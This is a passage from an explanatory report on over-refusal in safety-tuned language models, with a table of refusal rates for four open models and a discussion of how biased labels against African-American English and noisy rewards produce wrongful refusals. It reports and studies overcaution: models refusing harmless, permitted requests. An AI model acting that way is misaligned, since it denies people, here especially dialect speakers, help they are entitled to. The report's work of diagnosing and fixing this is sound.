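
| Model | Stock statement only | Rationale only | Interaction (points) |
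|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% → 18% | 65% → 66% | −29 |
| Mistral-7B | 55% → 43% | 76% → 66% | −2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% → 39% | 68% → 59% | −6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% → 19% | 71% → 56% | −8 |

In Llama, adding safety data greatly increased over-refusal when the answers were stock statements alone, but not when they were rationales alone. When the answers combined both, compliance fell only from 40% to 34%. Someone who varied the amount of data but tested only one form of refusal could therefore have concluded that the amount matters greatly, slightly or not at all, depending on the form. The effect of more data depended much less on the form of refusal in the other three models, where more data also increased over-refusal after training on rationales.

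Rationales were better than statements for usefulness at every size, and they made little difference to safety. With 256 examples, Llama complied with 2% and 6% of the prompts in two sets of harmful prompts after training on rationales, and with 3% and 2% after training on statements. The experiment didn't vary label quality, include contrasting examples, or measure refusals by group. Larger safety sets probably also meant more training steps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more optimization.

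*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) also provides some evidence on how label errors interact with optimization. It describes two reward models, one trained on clean preferences and one on data in which the researchers had reversed 30% of the preferences at random. As scored by a separate model, answers kept improving throughout reinforcement learning with the clean reward but got worse late in training with the noisy one. A developer who saw only the noisy run might blame the decline on too much training, although the same procedure worked well with better labels. Training with the noisy reward also moved the model further from the original, which may explain part of the decline. Random reversals are also a poor imitation of bias against a dialect, where the errors all go in the same direction.

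### What a mismatched fix costs

Enlarging a model doesn't correct biased labels and can make their effect worse. Suppose biased labels mark 20% of harmless requests in African-American English (AAE) as ones to refuse. A small model learns this imperfectly and refuses 12% of harmless AAE requests, while a larger model that fits the labels perfectly refuses 20%. If the developer evaluates both models with the same labels, the larger one also appears more accurate, because the test counts its wrong refusals as correct.

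Other mismatches waste effort or make the model less safe. If a shortcut is the cause, a developer could spend months relabelling data that was already correct. Shortening the training would reduce the shortcut's effect, but the model would also learn less about harmful requests. If suppression is the cause, more examples of careful answers to direct questions will raise the model's score on the direct test but leave the indirect bias in place. Contrasting examples can fail in a similar way when a biased reward model grades them, since it may still score a refusal above the correct answer.

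The tests and fixes can be ordered by the effort and money they require. Swaps, paraphrases and indirect tests need only the finished model, and many developers already save copies during training that they can use to see when the harm appeared. Fine-tuning with a few hundred contrasting examples takes somewhat more work. Repairing labels requires people who know the dialect or community, and a larger model costs more every time someone uses it, so enlarging the model makes sense only after ruling out the causes that are easier to test.
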